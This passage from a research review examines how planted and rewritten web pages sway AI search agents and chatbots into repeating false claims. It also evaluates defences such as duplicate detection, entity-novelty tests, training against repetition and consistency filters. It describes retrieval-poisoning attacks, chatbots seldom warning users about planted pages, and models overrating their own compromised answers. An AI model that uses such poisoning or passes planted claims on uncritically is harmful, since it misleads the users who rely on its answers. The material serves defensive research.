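The simulated users were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would change their minds in the same way. It also doesn't separate the effect of the number of accounts from the effect of what they wrote, because adding accounts added both arguments and apparent supporters. He and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that the method is feasible.

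### What the reader of the answer can see

Someone looking through a page of search results may notice that every result comes from an unfamiliar blog, or that several have nearly the same headline. Guerra and colleagues argue that a chatbot's written answer hides these clues. In their experiment, chatbots gave a warning in only 26.8% of the cases where they cited or used a planted page. The researchers did not test how people responded to the answers.

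People can learn to discount an expert whose name keeps recurring, but they won't see the repetition if an AI's answer combines several posts that cite one expert into "experts recommend".

An answer can even add support that the pages never contained. In Luo and Chen's test, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended an invented brand of screen protector and described it as popular in technical communities, although the altered pages didn't mention any discussion there. Such phrases were 1.5 to 11 times as frequent in answers that recommended an invented brand as in answers that did not. A reader could therefore think that many users were satisfied with a brand that appeared on only one altered page.

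Planted pages can also affect answers that don't recommend the product. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's claim. Among answers that resisted the citation chain, 15% still moved by at least 0.3 compared with the same model's answer to unaltered results. Search agent users normally don't have that second answer to compare.

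GPT-5.4 mini, acting as an outside judge with no information about the attacks, gave compromised answers an average credibility score of 0.39, compared with 0.79 for answers the attacks failed to compromise. A careful person might also notice that the compromised answers are weaker, but the researchers did not test this. A model's rating of its own answer is less reliable. On the consumer technology questions, models gave their own compromised answers an average of 0.61, while the outside judge gave the same answers 0.30.

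Asking a different chatbot helps only if it finds different evidence or judges the same evidence better. If both chatbots base their recommendation on the same three planted pages, the second answer gives the reader almost no more reason to believe the recommendation.

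## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

Several remedies make models accept fewer repeated falsehoods, and in some tests the best of them removed more than three quarters of the errors. They usually have a drawback, most often that the model also stops accepting some true claims. None of them helps much when separate parties agree to tell the same lie.

### Removing copies before the model reads

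If a developer removes copies before the model sees them, the model doesn't have to discount them. The detector that Metales and colleagues ran on news articles compares runs of five words. It divides the number of runs that two articles share by the number of distinct runs across both. If each article has 300 runs and they share 240, there are 360 distinct runs, so the score is 240/360, or 0.67. The detector links any pair that scores at least 0.6.

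Light editing doesn't lower the score much. The edited reprints still had a median score of 0.81, and the detector caught 92% of them. The rewrites by language models had median scores of about 0.05, and the detector missed them all.

Rewrites are hard to tell from independent reports by comparing meaning instead of wording, because two reporters who cover the same event separately also write articles with similar meanings. Metales and colleagues tried several embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On a scale where 1 is identical, the median similarity to the original was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for confirmed independent reports, depending on the model.

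Checking whether the later article contains new names, dates, numbers or quotations gave better results. A reporter who does original work usually picks some up, for instance from another witness. *Entity novelty* is the share of these items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one, and a score below 0.4 marks the later article as a copy.

Suppose the home-improvement site's page about the water filter contains five such items, and four of them are in the press release. Its novelty is 1/5, or 0.2, so the test correctly links the two. The consumer magazine's article has ten items, and seven are new, such as its own measurements, so it scores 0.7 and stays separate. Suppose a local reporter then takes four items from the press release and adds a plumber's name, the name of the town's water company and two local prices. That article scores 4/8, or 0.5, and counts as independent,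 although everything it says about lead comes from the manufacturer.

The test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81% of those by Llama 3.2. When phi4 also invented a few details for each article, the test caught 74%. It wrongly linked only 1 of 100 pairs that two of the researchers both labelled independent. But when journalists had reworked material from one source, it caught 11 of 63 pairs, or 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of those pairs and wrongly link 5 of the 100 independent ones.

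The five-word comparison separates these natural cases from independent reports better than entity novelty does, because some journalists keep long passages from their source. A developer would therefore want both tests. Neither test shows whether a later article confirms or denies the earlier one, since "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names.

### How much removal helps

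Metales and colleagues then simulated a model that keeps learning from the news. Reports arrived over 30 days, a rule or a judge model decided which claims to accept, and a small student model trained on those. Half the true claims had one source, and the rest had two or three. Each lie came as an original with ten copies, as an original with ten rewrites, or from two sources that had agreed on it without copying each other. The simulated detector linked 92% of the copies and none of the rewrites. The table shows the share of claims accepted.

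| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Lies agreed by two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept after two groups of copies | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4 judges all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4 judges one report per group | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judges all reports | 85% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
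| Gemini 2.5 Flash judges one report per group | 84% | 65% | 80% | 69% |

Counting reports without a judge is the worst rule, because it accepts every copied lie and rejects most true claims. Counting groups does little better. A lie appears to have two sources if the detector misses even one of ten copies, which has a probability of 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. With twenty copies the probability would be 81%, so an attacker gains by sending more.

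Showing a judge only the earliest report from each group works better. Across four judges, it lowered acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it usually accepts a claim even when it sees only one report.

Once a lie had been accepted, repeating it in training made little difference. The student absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report and 83% when it trained on each claim once. This may be because the student kept replaying accepted claims during training.

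In a final test, the researchers ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles with the claims inserted. Showing phi4 only one report per group cut its acceptance of copied lies from 57% to 9%, of reworded lies from 67% to 14%, and of reworded lies with invented details from 67% to 34%. The result for copies is partly circular, because the same detector had found the groups of reprints that carried those lies. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, but they come from only 20 original articles with ten rewrites of each kind. Phi4 also read only the outlet's name and the claim, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to full articles.

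phi4 accepted 2.4 points fewer true claims in this test. Llama 3.2 went from accepting 34% of them to 24%, a loss of almost a third. Repetition had been persuading it of true claims as well as lies, and removing the copies removed both effects.

### Training a model to discount repetition

A developer can also leave the copies in place and train the model to respond to them differently. Schuster and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models they tested. They kept one version of the model fixed and trained another to imitate it. Each training example paired a prompt containing two conflicting tables with a version of that prompt in which one table appeared twice.

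Training penalized the model when its answers differed from the answer a fixed version of it gave to the unrepeated prompt. In the loss, differences on the unrepeated prompt had a weight of 0.2, and differences on the repeated prompt had a weight of 0.8. The model therefore learned to answer as if the repetition were absent, while keeping most of its preferences between sources.

The training cut the effect of repeating a table with no source from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The model's ordinary preference for the government table also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so its effect carried over to kinds of source it had not included.

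The 79.2% figure comes from combining the training with a prompt that told the model to consider credibility, so it can't be attributed to training alone. The training may also have taught the model to discount agreement in general, a drawback that this experiment could not reveal. The repeated tables were always exact copies, and the model never trained on a second table with separately gathered information.

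Huang and colleagues addressed that risk by training their two small models on matched sets of prompts that include both copied reports and new observations. Ordinary training gives the model the correct probability for some prompts in each set. The new method adds rules about how the answers should relate. Adding reports that only repeat old evidence should not change the answer, and a new observation should have the same effect however many such reports came before it.

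With the new method, eight reports that only repeated old evidence moved the models' log-odds by 0.09 and 0.12, about a tenth as much as after ordinary training. The difference between the models' answers to a copied report and to a new observation rose to 78% and 77% of the correct size, so they had not simply stopped responding to reports.

When the starting probabilities and the sources' track records took values absent from training, the models responded to new evidence more accurately, but their probabilities were further from the correct ones overall. The new method showed the models 13 prompts from each set instead of 7, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples. If a detector wrongly labelled an independent report as a copy, a model trained this way would presumably ignore real evidence.

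Developers also publish guidance on how their models should treat sources. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions in text from web pages and tools have no authority. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise tells the model to treat such instructions as information, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. This guidance is sensible, but scepticism about unreliable websites doesn't help when two respectable newspapers have printed the same press release.

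### Teaching agents to keep searching

Copies of a claim can keep the best page out of a search agent's results, so the agent never weighs it. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave agents questions that take several steps to research. The researchers knew which Wikipedia passage answered each question, left it in the collection, and added up to eight rewrites of a false claim. The agents could search four times and saw three passages each time.

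For questions that an agent had answered correctly without the false pages, the most important factor was whether it still found the original passage. With eight rewrites in the collection, three versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer 25–34% of the time when they had found the passage and 70–85% of the time when they had not. This gap may be partly because the passage is easier to find for easier questions. But the rewrites clearly filled the top results and led agents to stop early. As rewrites increased from one to eight, the share of searches that reached the original passage fell from 53–72% to 20–31%.

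Yang and colleagues compared several defences with eight rewrites present. The first column of the table covers only the questions that each system answered correctly without false pages, and the other two columns cover all questions.

| Defence for Qwen2.5-7B | Switched to the false answer | Found the original passage | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 63.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
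| Provenance gate | 59.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 48.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| TrustRAG | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec and TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

Near-duplicate removal failed because the false pages were rewrites. The provenance gate merges pages built on the same template, but the false pages shared no template, so it did not merge them. MADAM-RAG, in which several model instances debate the documents, gave no answer to 76% of the questions even when there were no false pages. TrustRAG, which filters out clusters of similar passages, worked better against eight rewrites than against three, presumably because a larger cluster is easier to detect.

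EchoSpec trains the agent itself. It starts with example searches that go past the false pages to the original passage, then has the agent practise for rewards. A correct answer earns 1 point if the agent has found the original passage and 0.25 if it has not. Declining to answer earns 1 point if the researchers have deleted the evidence and nothing if they have not. A wrong answer loses 0.1 points.

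With the small penalty for wrong answers, an agent that has found the evidence and has probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) on average if it answers. Answering is better than declining only if *p* is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The usual training for search agents has no penalty, so any guess is worth making. After that training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 3% to 14% of questions whose evidence had been deleted, down from 47%.

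EchoSpec still leaves most questions wrong or unanswered, but the questions are hard. Even without false pages, the untrained Qwen models and an existing search agent answered only 17% to 26% correctly. The trained agent was also not good at recognising when evidence was missing. It declined 37.6% of questions when the evidence was absent and 27.8% when it was present. Training also requires questions whose original passage someone has already identified, and these are hard to collect for disputed topics on the live web.

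### Looking for pages that disagree

In GroupQA, finding even one opposing page made rewrites less persuasive, and some systems now search for such pages. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the retrieved pages into sentences and uses a second model to label pairs from different pages as supporting or contradicting each other. The system also searches for evidence against the leading claims, then discards claims until the rest are mostly consistent. If too many contradictions remain, or the claims left come from too few websites, the model answers from what it learned in training.

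This worked well in their tests, in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted errors into real passages. The system raised the factual accuracy score of GPT-4o-mini's own answers from 54 to 83 out of 100 when half of the passages contained errors, and from 40 to 78 when all of them did. But the model scored 76 with no passages, so the gain in the second case came almost entirely from ignoring what it had retrieved. Ignoring passages would not help with a new water filter, because the model would have learned nothing about it in training.

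The system also relies on the assumption that true claims agree across sites and false ones contradict each other, which fails when repetition is organised. A claim scores higher when more sentences on other pages support it, so the two newspapers that reprinted the press release would raise the score of the manufacturer's claim. They would also add two websites to the measure of how varied the evidence is.

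### Limiting what one group of pages can do

Other methods try to stop a minority of planted pages from deciding the answer. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a model answers the question from each page separately, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers are consistent, using search rank to break ties, and the first model writes the final answer from that set. Shen and colleagues prove that the set is very likely to exclude every planted page if there are many pages, at most a fifth are planted, and the second model rarely makes mistakes.

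*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the pages that resemble the majority. It measures how each page changes a separate model's internal representation of the question, then drops the pages whose effect is unlike that of most others. With one planted page in ten, this cut the attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 38% to 3% on one set of questions. Without any attack, the method lowered accuracy on those questions from 78% to 71%, and on another set from 86% to 72%. It also roughly doubled the time per question, to about a second. In a test with Mistral-7B, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one once four or more of the ten pages were planted.

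These methods can increase the error when the copies are in the majority. In the filter case, Shen and colleagues' system would keep the four pages that answer yes and discard the laboratory's. Even if the copies were removed first, the press release and the magazine would still outnumber the laboratory's page two to one. Both systems choose which pages the model may read, but under probability theory the dissenting page should be kept and given its proper weight.

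Bara describes a method by Wu (2026) that discounts related reports by multiplying the weight of each report in a group of *m* by 1/[1 + ρ(*m* − 1)], where ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors. The method applies Clemen and Winkler's formula to each group. If the three pages based on the press release are pure copies, ρ is 1, each page counts as a third, and together they count as one report. If ρ is 0.5, each counts as a half, and together they count as 1.5. The laboratory keeps its full weight in both cases. The discount keeps the partial evidence in later reports, which the instruction to count each source once discards, but someone has to supply the groups and estimate ρ.

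### Where the remedies fail

When two sources agree on a lie but write their own reports, there is no copied text to detect. On the real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of such lies when it saw every report and 61% after the detectors had run. The rule that accepts a claim once two groups report it, with no judge, accepted 99%. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the outlets, when they published and whether they share mistakes. Bara proved that content alone can't always reveal a shared origin, so some outside information of this kind is necessary. It would help more with newspapers under one owner than with a campaign that hides who owns its sites.

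Requiring a second source also blocks true claims that have only one, such as a laboratory's new finding or a local paper's own investigation. In the simulation, the two-group rule accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had a single source, but only 22% when four fifths did. A judge that is allowed to answer Unsure can hold such a claim back until more evidence arrives, without calling it false.

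The opposite mistake is to merge reports that really are independent. When Metales and colleagues raised the simulated rate of this mistake from 5% to 30%, phi4's acceptance of true claims fell from 49% to 42%, and it accepted no fewer copied lies. A mistaken merge hides a page from the model completely, whereas labelling suspected copies would leave them in the context. Models such as Claude Opus 5.5 can weigh labelled reports almost exactly, but the labels in those experiments were always correct, unlike those a real detector would produce.
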